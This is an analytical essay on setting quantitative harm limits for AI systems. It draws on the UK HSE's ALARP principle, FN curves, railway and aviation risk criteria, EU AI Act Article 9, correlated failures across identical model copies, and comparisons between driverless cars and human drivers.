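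Most AI errors don't kill anyone, and HSE has no comparable figures for wrongful debt or discrimination. Its 2001 account of workplace chemicals offers a way to set limits when nobody can calculate the probability of harm. If a substance appeared harmless below some level of exposure, regulators set the limit at that level, less a safety margin, provided good practice could meet it. If no level was known to be safe, they set a ceiling that even the most difficult kind of work could reasonably meet, and every employer had to keep exposure as far below it as reasonably practicable.

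A regulator could treat a benefit-fraud detector in the same way. A payment that arrives a day late probably does most households no lasting harm, so the regulator could set a maximum delay that they can absorb. Every wrongful eviction does harm, so the maximum rate would be the lowest that an agency with the most difficult caseload can reasonably achieve. Agencies with easier caseloads would have to achieve lower rates.

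### Limits in aviation and on the railways

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Levy and Perl contrast with the AI rules, applies to each type of failure in an aircraft's systems. European certification guidance for large aircraft explains the figure. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. The target for all system failures together was therefore one per 10 million flight hours. The guidance then assumes, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divides the allowance equally among them.

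A person's risk depends on how much they fly. If an aircraft only just met the overall target, a passenger who flies 50 hours a year would face a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000 from system failures, and a pilot who flies 800 hours would face 1 in 12,500. Both are within HSE's limits. The method requires engineers to list the ways a system can fail and estimate how often each will happen. Nobody can yet write a comparable list for a large neural network, so copying the one-in-a-billion figure without the analysis behind it would achieve little.

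The European railway standard EN 50126 describes ALARP and two alternatives. The German one, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), starts from the annual death rate of children between 5 and 15, the age group least likely to die, and puts it at 2 in 10,000. A new system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000, to anyone's annual risk of death, to allow for a person's exposure to about 20 technical systems at once.

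Both inputs look dated. HSE lists 1999 death rates from all causes of 1 in 6,907 for British boys aged 5 to 14 and 1 in 8,696 for girls, and a twentieth of those rates is roughly 1 in 150,000. If a person encounters 200 AI systems rather than 20 machines, the risk allowed for each system would also have to be much smaller.

The French alternative is GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". A new system must be at least as safe overall as the comparable one already in service. This suits AI well where there is a record of human performance to compare it with. However, a system can pass overall while shifting risk from one group to another. Suppose that human-driven taxis kill 70 passengers and 30 pedestrians a year, and their driverless replacements kill 35 passengers and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 100 to 85, so the new fleet passes, although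 it kills 20 more pedestrians. A regulator who uses GAMAB should apply it to each group as well as to the total.

### ALARP and gross disproportion

The English Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an unsupported underground road collapsed. Under the ruling, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the mine owner must weigh the risk against the "sacrifice" of money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner can refuse the safeguard only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". Cost carries less weight as the risk grows, according to another passage of the judgment that appears in UKOPA's guide for pipeline operators, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020).

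In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a safeguard if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, it must adopt the safeguard unless the costs grossly exceed the benefits, and it must prove that they do. According to HSE, spending £1m to spare five employees bruised knees is clearly grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly not.

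Most decisions don't require a calculation, because HSE and industry have agreed on good practice and the inspector checks whether the company follows it. If a new technology has no established practice, the company follows whatever existing practice fits and then asks what more it could do. It must adopt every reasonably practicable measure, even if a cheaper and less protective option exists.

A formal calculation needs a price for safety. In 2001 HSE used about £1m for each death prevented, and twice that for deaths from cancer. The £1m figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their chance of death by 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 such people would together pay £1m to prevent one expected death. It is not the worth of anybody's life. HSE took the figure from the transport department's road-safety appraisals, where the value has since passed £2m.

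The company may count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a safeguard, along with any lost productivity. It must subtract direct savings, such as fewer damaged vehicles. It can't include the price of a deluxe version where a standard one would do, and it can't use a shortage of money as an excuse.

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, turns the legal test into a formula. A company may decline a safeguard if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than a "disproportion factor". No statute or judgment sets that factor. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which guides inspectors of hazardous sites, suggests at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks that are close to broadly acceptable. The factor is at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk, and inspectors use their judgement between these two levels. Even when the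 risk is close to broadly acceptable, a company may have to adopt a safeguard with a ratio of 2 or less, because the estimates are too rough to distinguish 2 from 1.

### When a safeguard moves the risk to someone else

Suppose a company that operates delivery robots could pay attendants to stop traffic at the busiest crossings. The attendants would cost £3m a year and prevent one bystander's death a year, valued at £2m (these figures are invented). The ratio of cost to benefit is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, so under HSE's guidance the company should probably hire them even if the risk is already low.

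But the attendants work in traffic, and on average 0.3 of them die each year. HSE tells inspectors to subtract any risk a safeguard adds for other people from its benefit. The net saving is 0.7 deaths, worth £1.4m, and the ratio rises to about 2.1. If the robots' risk is close to broadly acceptable, the company can now argue against hiring the attendants. Near the upper limit, where the factor is 10, it must still hire them. The ratio passes 2 when more than 0.25 attendants die for each bystander saved.

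This subtraction counts an attendant's death and a bystander's death equally, although only the attendants applied for the job and are paid for it. Giving a bystander's death 1.25 times the weight of an attendant's, as in the earlier choice between braking settings, brings the ratio back down to about 1.6. Even a modest weight can therefore decide a close case, so the company should disclose the weight it used.

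The ratio also doesn't account for how many attendants share the danger. With 600 attendants, each faces a 1 in 2,000 chance of death a year. With only 200, the chance is 1 in 667, which exceeds HSE's limit for workers. The company would then have to protect the attendants better or find another safeguard, whatever the ratio.

Under HSE's guidance, a company needs to count a transferred risk only as far as it controls that risk. In HSE's example, a railway raises its fares and some passengers may switch to driving, which is more dangerous. The railway need not include the resulting road deaths in its assessment, though HSE says the government may properly consider them. Under the same rule, a taxi company could add an expensive safeguard, raise its fares and ignore the customers who drive home drunk instead. The resulting deaths would then go uncounted unless the regulator included them.

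### What Article 9 of the AI Act requires

Lawyers disagree about which kind of test the EU AI Act's phrase "judged to be acceptable" requires, particularly whether a developer may consider cost.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, required developers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that this was unworkable because a developer can always add another safeguard, and a rule that ignores cost sets no stopping point. They cited medical devices, where EU law used the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase as equivalent to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), and the European version then ruled out "economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices reported that nobody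 knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost analysis in a separate document.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which required developers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" until the remaining risk could be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". They also suggested ALARP as a compromise. They conceded that "feasible" would be practicable only if lawyers read it alongside the amendments' other references to reasonableness.

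The final Act includes the Parliament's "technically feasible" but leaves out "reasonably" before "judged". Taken literally, the Act could be stricter than ALARP. For example, a small developer of hiring software might be able to halve wrongful rejections of disabled applicants by building a second model that costs more than the company's total sales. ALARP might excuse the developer from building it if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm, but the Act's literal wording would not, because the second model is technically feasible.

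Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the final text as a version of ALARP that requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. He compares banned uses of AI, such as social scoring, to HSE's unacceptable region, and high-risk systems to its tolerable region.

Some wording in the European Commission's text of Article 9 supports him. The article concerns only risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information. It requires "appropriate and targeted" measures and "adequate" design rather than the best possible design. An obligation to adopt every feasible measure at any cost would be hard to reconcile with this wording.

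Other parts of the text fit ALARP poorly. Article 9 never mentions cost, reasonable practicability or gross disproportion, and Teichmann's source for the gross disproportion test is a paper on investment risk. The "appropriate balance" the article calls for is between measures that fulfil the Act's several requirements, not between money and safety. The comparison with HSE's regions is also loose, because HSE rules out any activity whose risk is too high, whereas the Act bans AI according to its purpose. A diagnostic system that killed 1 patient in 100 would far exceed HSE's limits but would not be on the Act's list of banned uses.

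The word "reasonably" could make the Act weaker than ALARP. Read literally, Article 9 doesn't cover a risk that developers can't reasonably reduce by design or information. But under HSE's framework, a large risk that nobody can reduce is the clearest reason to stop the activity. A court could avoid this gap in the Act by following Schuett, who reads the duty to bring risk to an acceptable level as a duty to abandon a system that can't reach it.

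ALARP is therefore a plausible way to decide what is acceptable under Article 9, but the text doesn't require it. *Truly risk based regulation of artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis, which suggests that a developer also can't count on a system's usefulness to excuse its dangers. A developer who rejects a feasible design change on cost alone is taking a legal risk. It would be prudent to record why the change was inappropriate for reasons other than cost, for example because it would have reduced the system's accuracy for other people.

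Nobody has to settle the question soon, because amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission's text of 27 July 2026 retains the disputed phrases. The draft European standard on AI risk management matters because developers who follow an officially recognised standard are legally presumed to comply. Fraser and Bello y Villarino worry that the committees who write such standards consist largely of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. If the final standard specifies how much risk reduction is enough, those committees will in effect have chosen the test.

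### Objections to ALARP

ALARP depends on calculations by the company that would pay for the safeguard. HSE's inspectors scrutinise them, but HSE accepts that an estimate of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the crossing attendants might prevent anything from 0.3 to 3 deaths a year, the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 0.5, even without counting any deaths among the attendants. A company that doesn't want to hire them can choose a low estimate that is still defensible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino make the same point about commercial AI developers, who have an interest in resolving uncertainties in favour of lower costs.

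When the uncertainty is large, HSE errs on the side of caution and expects companies to adopt any measure that looks reasonable at first sight. This works if an inspector reads the file, but the drafts that Fraser and Bello y Villarino examined let companies certify their own high-risk systems by default. A regulator could reduce the problem by setting the value of a prevented death, the disproportion factor and the list of harms to include. The company would then supply only the engineering estimates, which an outsider can check.

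A second objection is that pricing harm in money gives the least protection where the counted losses are small. In an invented example, a fraud detector wrongly flags 1,000 claimants a year, and each loses £300 in bank charges and late fees. Reviewers who could prevent all of these errors would cost £1m, or 3.3 times the £300,000 loss, so the agency may be able to refuse to hire them if the risk is low. If the errors also cause 50 evictions, priced at £10,000 each, the loss rises to £800,000, the ratio falls to 1.25, and the agency should probably hire the reviewers. The decision therefore depends on whether anyone counts the evictions and who prices them.

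HSE avoids the crudest form of this problem by using one benchmark for everybody, so a banker's death doesn't count for more than a cleaner's. It also admits that there are no agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person. Discrimination and lost faith in the benefits office have no accepted price either. An assessor should list such harms beside the ratio instead of giving them an arbitrary value or leaving them out, which in effect values them at zero.

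The most serious difficulty in applying ALARP to AI is the lack of settled good practice. ALARP is manageable in a factory because inspectors and companies can usually rely on agreed measures, such as machine guards, and seldom have to argue from first principles. Even established industries struggle when there are no agreed measures. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, written for Britain's nuclear industry, acknowledges that uncertainty can add cost and delay to projects.

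AI developers have to argue from first principles far more often, and their models may change before anyone has agreed on the answer. Copying the largest companies is a poor substitute for agreed good practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that Google announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, to avoid falling behind OpenAI. If good practice had meant whatever Google did, the standard for everyone else would have fallen too. HSE recognises a practice only after discussing it with employers, trade unions, suppliers and safety professionals. For AI, those discussions would also need to include benefit claimants, cyclists and others who are involved only because a system can harm them.

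## Converting a limit on harm into an error rate

HSE states its limits as yearly chances of death, but engineers measure how often an AI system gets a decision wrong. To convert one into the other, we also need n, the number of the system's decisions that affect a person in a year, and h, the chance that an error kills that person. If the error rate is e, the person's yearly risk of death is about n × e × h. To keep that risk within a limit L, the error rate can be at most L ÷ (n × h).

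Suppose the heaviest user of a medical-advice system consults it 50 times a year, and 1 error in 1,000 is fatal (all the figures for this system are invented). HSE's ceiling for the public is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, so the highest permissible error rate is 0.0001 ÷ (50 × 0.001) = 0.002, or 0.2%. Reducing that user's risk to the broadly acceptable level of one in a million would require an error rate of 1 in 50,000.

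According to *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, an extra annual risk of 1 in 10,000 would shorten an average person's life expectancy by about 117 days, compared with one day for an annual risk of 1 in a million.

Dutch engineers do the same calculation for floods. In TU Delft's example, the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year and a flood kills 1 in 10 of the people exposed to it, so the area may flood at most once in 10,000 years. The 1 in 10 comes from research on past floods. An AI developer seldom has comparable evidence for h, and a wrong guess can greatly change the permissible error rate. If 1 error in 100 is fatal rather than 1 in 1,000, the medical system's permissible rate falls from 0.2% to 0.02%. To estimate h, the developer would need to follow up a sample of people who received wrong advice, because some will ignore it or see a doctor anyway.

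The limit can depend on whether the person chose the risk. The Dutch flood committee starts from 1 in 10,000 and multiplies it by a "policy factor", which is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving, 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for living near a factory. On that scale, the 0.2% error rate might be acceptable for someone who chooses to use the medical app, but the limit would fall to 0.02% for a patient whose hospital uses the same system without asking her. The committee derived its factors from accident statistics, so they have the same weakness as Starr's, but the tenfold reduction matches HSE's benchmark for new nuclear stations.

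### The most exposed person sets the rate

The average user consults the medical system only twice a year. If the developer used that figure in the formula, the permissible error rate would be 5%. The heaviest user would then face a yearly risk of 50 × 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 400, which is 25 times the ceiling.

The heaviest user isn't always the most exposed person either. A cancer patient might consult the system 10 times a year, but if 1 error in 100 would kill her, n × h is 0.1 for her and 0.05 for the heaviest user. Protecting her requires an error rate of 0.1%. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, give a similar example from the chemical industry, where an accident kills six of the 30 operators who share the shifts and four of the eight maintenance technicians. If the accident happens, more operators die,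 but each technician has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the dead, compared with 1 in 5 for each operator.

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. A rate of 0.2% could mean that the system gives 1 user in 500 the wrong answer every time, perhaps because it doesn't recognise their rare disease. If such a person consulted it 50 times a year, their annual risk of death would be about 1 in 20. The e in the formula therefore has to be the error rate for that person or for people like them.

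A company might also try to meet the limit by reducing n. If it restricted each account to 10 consultations a year, the formula would permit an error rate of 1%, but the heaviest user could open more accounts or move to another app that runs on the same model. HSE has faced this problem in factories. According to *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (Baybutt, 2012), HSE assesses hypothetical people partly to stop employers from complying by rotating staff through a dangerous job.

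### Why the public needs a limit too

Suppose that 10 million people use the medical system, with the same average of two consultations a year. At an error rate of 0.2%, they receive 40,000 wrong answers a year, and about 40 people die as a result. If no one is more exposed than the heaviest user considered above, everyone is within HSE's individual limit. With 10,000 users and the same error rate, there would be about one death every 25 years.

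The government needs a separate limit on total harm and shouldn't try to control it by dividing the individual limit by the number of users. One person's tolerable risk doesn't depend on how many others share it, and Stanley and colleagues list this division among the errors they meet in practice.

That total should cover the deaths that all copies of the system together are expected to cause in a year, including deaths of third parties. If the system tells a contagious man that he is fit for work, his colleagues are at risk too. The total should also keep deaths caused separate from deaths prevented. A system that kills 40 people and saves 200 may well be worth having, but an official who sees only "160 lives saved" can't tell whether the 40 had anything in common.

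Engineers call the expected number of deaths in a year the "potential loss of life". Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, reports that the measure is easy to understand and useful for comparing designs, but that he knows of no organisation that sets a limit on it. There is therefore no established limit for judging whether 40 deaths a year are too many. The measure also gives the same result for 40 separate deaths every year as for 4,000 deaths on one day in a century.

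### How FN curves work

An FN curve distinguishes these two patterns. Suppose a plant has, on average, an accident that kills 2 people once every 10 years and one that kills 100 people once every 1,000 years. The frequency of accidents that kill at least 2 people is 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.101 a year. The frequency of accidents that kill at least 3 people is only 0.001 a year, and it stays at that level up to 100 deaths. The engineer plots these frequencies against the number of deaths, usually on scales where each step is a factor of ten, and checks that the curve stays below a limit line at every point.

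HSE's published limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people is only one point on such a graph. Many lines pass through it, including F(N) = 0.01/N and F(N) = 0.5/N².

| Deaths in one accident | Limit under 0.01/N, per year | Limit under 0.5/N², per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
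| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |

The steeper line is 20 times stricter for accidents that kill 1,000 or more people, but more lenient for accidents that kill fewer than 50. A company whose system kills people one at a time would therefore prefer the steeper line.

The slope determines how much weight each death gets. For a hazard that kills the same number of people every time it strikes, a limit of 0.01/N allows an average of 0.01 deaths a year, whether that number is 10 or 1,000. A limit of 0.5/N² allows an average of 0.05 deaths a year if the number is 10, but only 0.0005 if it is 1,000. In effect, the steeper line gives a death in the larger accident 100 times the weight of a death in the smaller one. Specialists call this extra weight "risk aversion" or "catastrophe aversion".

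TU Delft calls the shallower slope risk neutral, while Baybutt thinks it already contains some aversion. They disagree about how to group accidents. If a system's curve follows 0.01/N for its whole length, accidents that kill 10 to 99 people cause about as many deaths over time as those that kill 100 to 999. But accidents that kill exactly 500 people cause fewer deaths over time than those that kill exactly 50.

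Lewis found that national limits differ by a factor of more than 100. HSE's 2012 guidance for its inspectors uses the shallower slope and calls risks above the line "uncomfortably high" rather than intolerable. Stanley and colleagues suspect that this wording reflects a policy of not forcing companies to reduce such risks. The Dutch line for chemical plants is 0.001/N², which at 50 deaths is 500 times stricter than HSE's point, although Dutch authorities can permit a plant to exceed it if they give reasons. Lewis questions whether the Dutch limit is too restrictive to be useful.

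### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

The argument for giving large accidents extra weight is that they do damage that a death count leaves out. Three hundred poisoned patients in one night can overwhelm a town's hospital, so other patients die as well. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses an extreme example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares a certainty of 200 deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein argues that losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. The country would barely be able to function or help the survivors.

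The evidence is poor for another claim regulators make, that the public fears large accidents more. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, people preferred the option with a chance of many deaths at once. Three results showed an aversion to large accidents, and three were mixed. In one of the studies, 222 people judged whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought so, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

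All the choices in these studies were hypothetical, and the wording of such questions can reverse the answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble that might save all 600 people or none. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but 72% chose the certain outcome when it described the same outcomes as lives saved. The hypothetical choices are therefore weak evidence that people want large accidents to count for less, but they do undermine a regulator's claim to be following public opinion by counting them for more. *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) makes that criticism of agencies that already give large accidents extra weight.

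Giving extra weight to large accidents also leads to more deaths overall. A regulator who took the steeper line literally would spend money to prevent one expected death in a 1,000-death accident, even if the same money could prevent dozens of deaths in 10-death accidents. The families of those dozens could reasonably ask why their relatives' lives counted for less because they died in smaller accidents.

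Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that no formula based on the number of deaths can capture an accident's effect on society, partly because accidents also signal future trouble. This applies well to AI. If a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian because of a rare sensor fault, the public learns little about the rest of the fleet, but if the cause is a software flaw, every other taxi may do the same.

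The shallower slope seems the better default because an assessor can then add the overwhelmed hospital as a separate cost, with a figure that others can dispute. A steeper line includes the extra weight without showing the reason for it. This doesn't settle how to treat accidents large enough to disable a country's institutions, where Sunstein's argument is much stronger.

### What identical copies change

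The medical system's 40 expected deaths a year could come about in two ways. If its errors are independent, about 19 years in 20 will have between 28 and 52 deaths. Alternatively, the system could be harmless in most years but have a 1 in 100 chance each year of a faulty update that kills 4,000 people before anyone stops it. The average error rate over a long period can be the same in both cases.

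The Dutch flood committee's national criterion distinguishes the scattered errors from the faulty update, although both have an expected 40 deaths a year. It adds three times the standard deviation (a measure of how much deaths vary from year to year) to the expected number of deaths, and the sum must not exceed 100 times the policy factor. With a factor of 1, as for driving, the limit is 100. The scattered errors score 40 + 3 × 6.3, or about 59, and pass. The faulty update scores 40 + 3 × 398, or about 1,234, and fails. The committee designed the criterion for floods and factories, but the same calculation works for software.

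Driverless taxi fleets have already had both a shared flaw and a simultaneous failure. In June 2026 the American company Waymo recalled almost its entire US fleet of nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026). ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that, according to the US safety regulator, every recalled car had the flaw. The incidents happened separately, as cars came upon closed roads. In Wuhan, by contrast, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the road on the evening of 31 March 2026. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) describes the outage, and the OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers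 in Wuhan* (2026) records no injuries.

Identical copies do have the advantage that one correction can reach all of them, whereas a bad habit shared by thousands of human drivers can't be corrected in all of them at once.

The company can also release an update in stages. In the earlier example of 50 million boilers, there was a 1 in 100 chance each year that an update would kill 500 people. If the company sends the update to 1% of homes first, and any fault shows up there before the rest get it, a bad update kills about 5 people. The early homes are in no more danger than if every home got the update at once, and everybody else is much safer. It would still be unfair for the same homes to go first every time, so the company should rotate them.

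Buying models from several developers gives less protection than it appears to, because the models can make the same mistakes. Suppose one model misses 1% of dangerous drug doses and a hospital adds a second that also misses 1%. If their misses are independent, 1 dangerous dose in 10,000 gets past both. If the second model misses half of the doses that the first misses, 1 in 200 gets past both. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and warns that counting suppliers can overstate diversity.

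*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Those figures probably overstate how much the models' flaws overlap, because the study measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw. The hospital would learn more by running both models on the same set of dangerous doses and counting how many both miss.

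### What counts as one site

Applying HSE's limit for large accidents directly to a national product gives odd results. The 0.01/N line allows an accident that kills at least one person once in 100 years. The medical system's scattered errors kill 40 people a year, which exceeds the line by a factor of 4,000. Almost any widely used medicine would also exceed it. The faulty update exceeds the line by the same factor as the scattered errors, because this slope gives every death equal weight. On the steeper line, the scattered errors exceed the limit by a factor of 80 and the update by a factor of 320,000.

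HSE applies the limit to a "single major industrial activity", which it defines as one whose risk is assessed as a whole. Its examples include a cross-country pipeline and a railway line that carries dangerous goods, so the activity can extend beyond a fenced site. For AI, the closest equivalent is probably all the copies of a system that can fail for the same reason, such as those that receive the same update or depend on the same servers.

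A company would often gain from drawing the boundary more narrowly. Baybutt points out that if a plant's risk is twice the tolerable level, its owner could in theory split it into two plants and meet the limit without reducing the risk. A software company could do the same by selling one model under two brand names.

How hazards are divided into systems can change whether they meet a limit, even when the division is honest. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, consider a limit line of 1/N and two systems, one with an accident that kills 10 people once in 10 years and the other with an accident that kills 100 people once in 100 years. Assessed separately, each is exactly at its limit. If a regulator assesses them together and adds their limits, the line becomes 2/N, and the combined risk is 55% of what the line permits. If the regulator treats them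 as one system with the original limit, the combined risk exceeds that limit by 10%. For this reason, Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, prefer to minimise the average harm from accidents, with extra weight for large ones if society wants it.

FN lines are still useful for finding rare disasters that an average hides, but the regulator has to decide how to group systems before a company submits its figures. Lewis describes a company that sets one limit for all its operations and divides it equally among 30 plants. The company sets that limit by asking how often a large accident could happen before shareholders, regulators and the public put it out of business. This makes sense for the company's directors, but the limit reflects how much risk the company can survive and ignores the neighbours' chances of survival.

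Dividing a national limit among sites works only if the sites fail independently. The Dutch line of 0.001/N² corresponds to a national limit shared among 1,000 independent installations. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run an AI system that is at this limit for accidents killing 10 people, which is 1 in 100,000 a year. If the systems fail independently, the country can expect one such accident per century. If all the hospitals run the same model and one flaw makes them fail together, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that 10,000 people die. The Dutch method would allow a single nationwide system to cause a disaster of that size only once in 100 million years, so the shared model's risk is 1,000 times the national limit even though each hospital meets its own.

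It therefore seems reasonable to let the allowance for scattered deaths grow with the number of people who benefit from a product, but not the allowance for failures that affect many copies at once. The developer of the shared model or the regulator would have to calculate the combined risk, because no single hospital can observe it.

The word "event" needs a definition too. If one software flaw kills 13 people in separate crashes over three months, an FN curve could show 13 accidents with one death each or one accident with 13 deaths. If all the harm a flaw causes before the company corrects it counted as one event, the company would have a reason to correct it quickly.

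### Several systems and one person

A patient might use the medical app, take a driverless taxi to hospital and receive a drug dose that software has checked. If each system exposed her to a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, her total would be 3 in 10,000.

Experts disagree on whether HSE's individual limit already allows for this. Baybutt reads it as covering all the hazards at one facility. Stanley and colleagues define individual risk as the sum of every hazard a person faces, at work and at home. They report that chemical companies usually reduce the limit tenfold when they assess a single type of accident, because they assume that about ten similar types could affect the same person. They call this a very generic rule of thumb that will often be wrong.

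If a regulator gave each AI system a tenth of the ceiling, the medical system's permissible error rate would fall from 0.2% to 0.02%. Equal shares are easy to administer, but they give a life-saving diagnostic tool and a delivery robot the same allowance. Baybutt suggests that a company could divide its allowance among its facilities according to the value of what each produces, but notes that the people a facility serves may not be the people it affects. A regulator who did this across companies would let the fleet that earned the most impose the largest share of a pedestrian's risk. Equal shares seem a better starting point, if the regulator adjusts them once it knows how many systems the most exposed people encounter.

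### Harms other than death

Most errors by a fraud detector or a hiring system won't kill anyone, so h must represent some other harm. One approach converts every harm into a fraction of a death. Stanley and colleagues count an injury as 0.1 of a death in their proposed targets for chemical plants, so they allow an accident that injures someone to happen ten times as often as one that kills someone.

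Suppose that 1 in 50 of the medical system's errors causes a serious injury, in addition to the 1 in 1,000 that kills. If each injury counts as a tenth of a death, the weighted harm per error is 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.003, and the permissible error rate for the heaviest user falls from 0.2% to about 0.07%. Injuries account for two-thirds of this harm, which a developer who considered only deaths would miss. However, HSE chose the 1-in-10,000 ceiling for deaths alone, so including injuries makes it stricter than HSE intended.

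It is much harder to choose a weight for a wrongful arrest or the exposure of someone's medical records. Baybutt found no commonly used criteria even for damage to property or the environment, which companies usually express in money. Weights also permit exchanges that many people would reject. If a wrongful arrest counts as 0.01 of a death, a police force could justify 100 wrongful arrests by preventing one killing, because the total harm would not rise, regardless of any complaint from the people arrested.

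A separate cap on each serious harm prevents an agency from offsetting that harm with benefits elsewhere. Suppose a regulator decides that no honest claimant should face more than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of missing the rent because of a fraud detector. The agency checks each claimant 12 times a year, and 1 false alarm in 20 leads to missed rent. The false-alarm rate can then be at most 0.001 ÷ (12 × 0.05), or about 0.17% per check. The cap would apply to claimants with irregular pay as a group, so the agency couldn't use the accuracy of its other decisions to excuse a 10% rate for them.

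When people encounter a system often, a cap on harm can require extremely low error rates. Suppose a commuter passes police facial-recognition cameras 500 times a year and 1 in 10 false matches leads to an arrest. Keeping her chance of wrongful arrest below 1 in 100,000 a year would require fewer than one false match per 5 million scans. If that is impossible, the police could have an officer check each match before making an arrest, or use the cameras less.

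Shared models also affect how serious a wrong decision is. If each of five employers wrongly rejects 1 in 10 suitable applicants and their mistakes are independent, all five reject only 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same model and it scores each applicant identically every time, all five reject 1 in 10. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research on this problem, known as systemic exclusion. Each employer can report the same 10% error rate in both cases, but a wrongly rejected applicant in the second case may lose a year's income rather than one interview. A cap on wrongful rejections would therefore need to depend on how many employers use the model.

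Caps are more arbitrary than HSE's numbers, which were anchored to death rates from coal mining and traffic. An agency can also avoid a cap by reclassifying a stopped payment as an "administrative delay". Caps don't cover small harms, even if a million people each lose an hour. They also fit privacy breaches poorly because one breach can affect millions of people. A regulator could draw an FN curve for the number of people whose records leak, but a simple count would rank a leak of a million email addresses above a leak of the home addresses of 100 people hiding from violent partners.

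Weights are therefore more useful for comparing two designs of the same system, and caps for deciding whether to use it at all. Several limits will usually apply at once, and the developer should calculate an error rate from each and adopt the lowest, much as the Dutch flood engineers do with their individual, societal and economic criteria. For the medical system, the individual limit on deaths gives a maximum error rate of 0.2%. A cap of 1 in 1,000 a year on serious injury to the heaviest user gives 0.1%. If the government will accept no more than 10 expected deaths a year among all 10 million users, the maximum is 0.05%. This is the lowest of the three, so the system can be wrong at most once in 2,000 consultations.

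## Comparing an AI system with the people it replaces: driverless cars

An error rate calculated from a limit on harm doesn't depend on how well people already do the job. Suppose the invented medical system is wrong once in 1,000 consultations. It fails the limit of once in 2,000, but if the doctors it would replace are wrong once in 500, rejecting it leaves patients with twice as many errors as using it would. Driverless cars are a good case for this comparison because there is a long record of crash data for human drivers and now a substantial one for one company, Waymo.

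### Which human driver to choose

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the report of a four-year legal review, considered three human baselines. The lowest is the average of all drivers on the road, including the drowsy, the drunk and the disqualified. The highest is a "competent and careful" driver, who causes very few accidents. The Commissions ranked the third, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, between these two, presumably because a driver can escape blame for a crash that a more careful one would have prevented.

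Whether a driverless car counts as safer can depend on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose that, over the same distance, average drivers have 100 injury crashes, careful drivers have 40 and a driverless car has 60 (invented figures). Its maker could truthfully advertise the car as 40% safer than an average driver, although it is also 50% more dangerous than a careful one.

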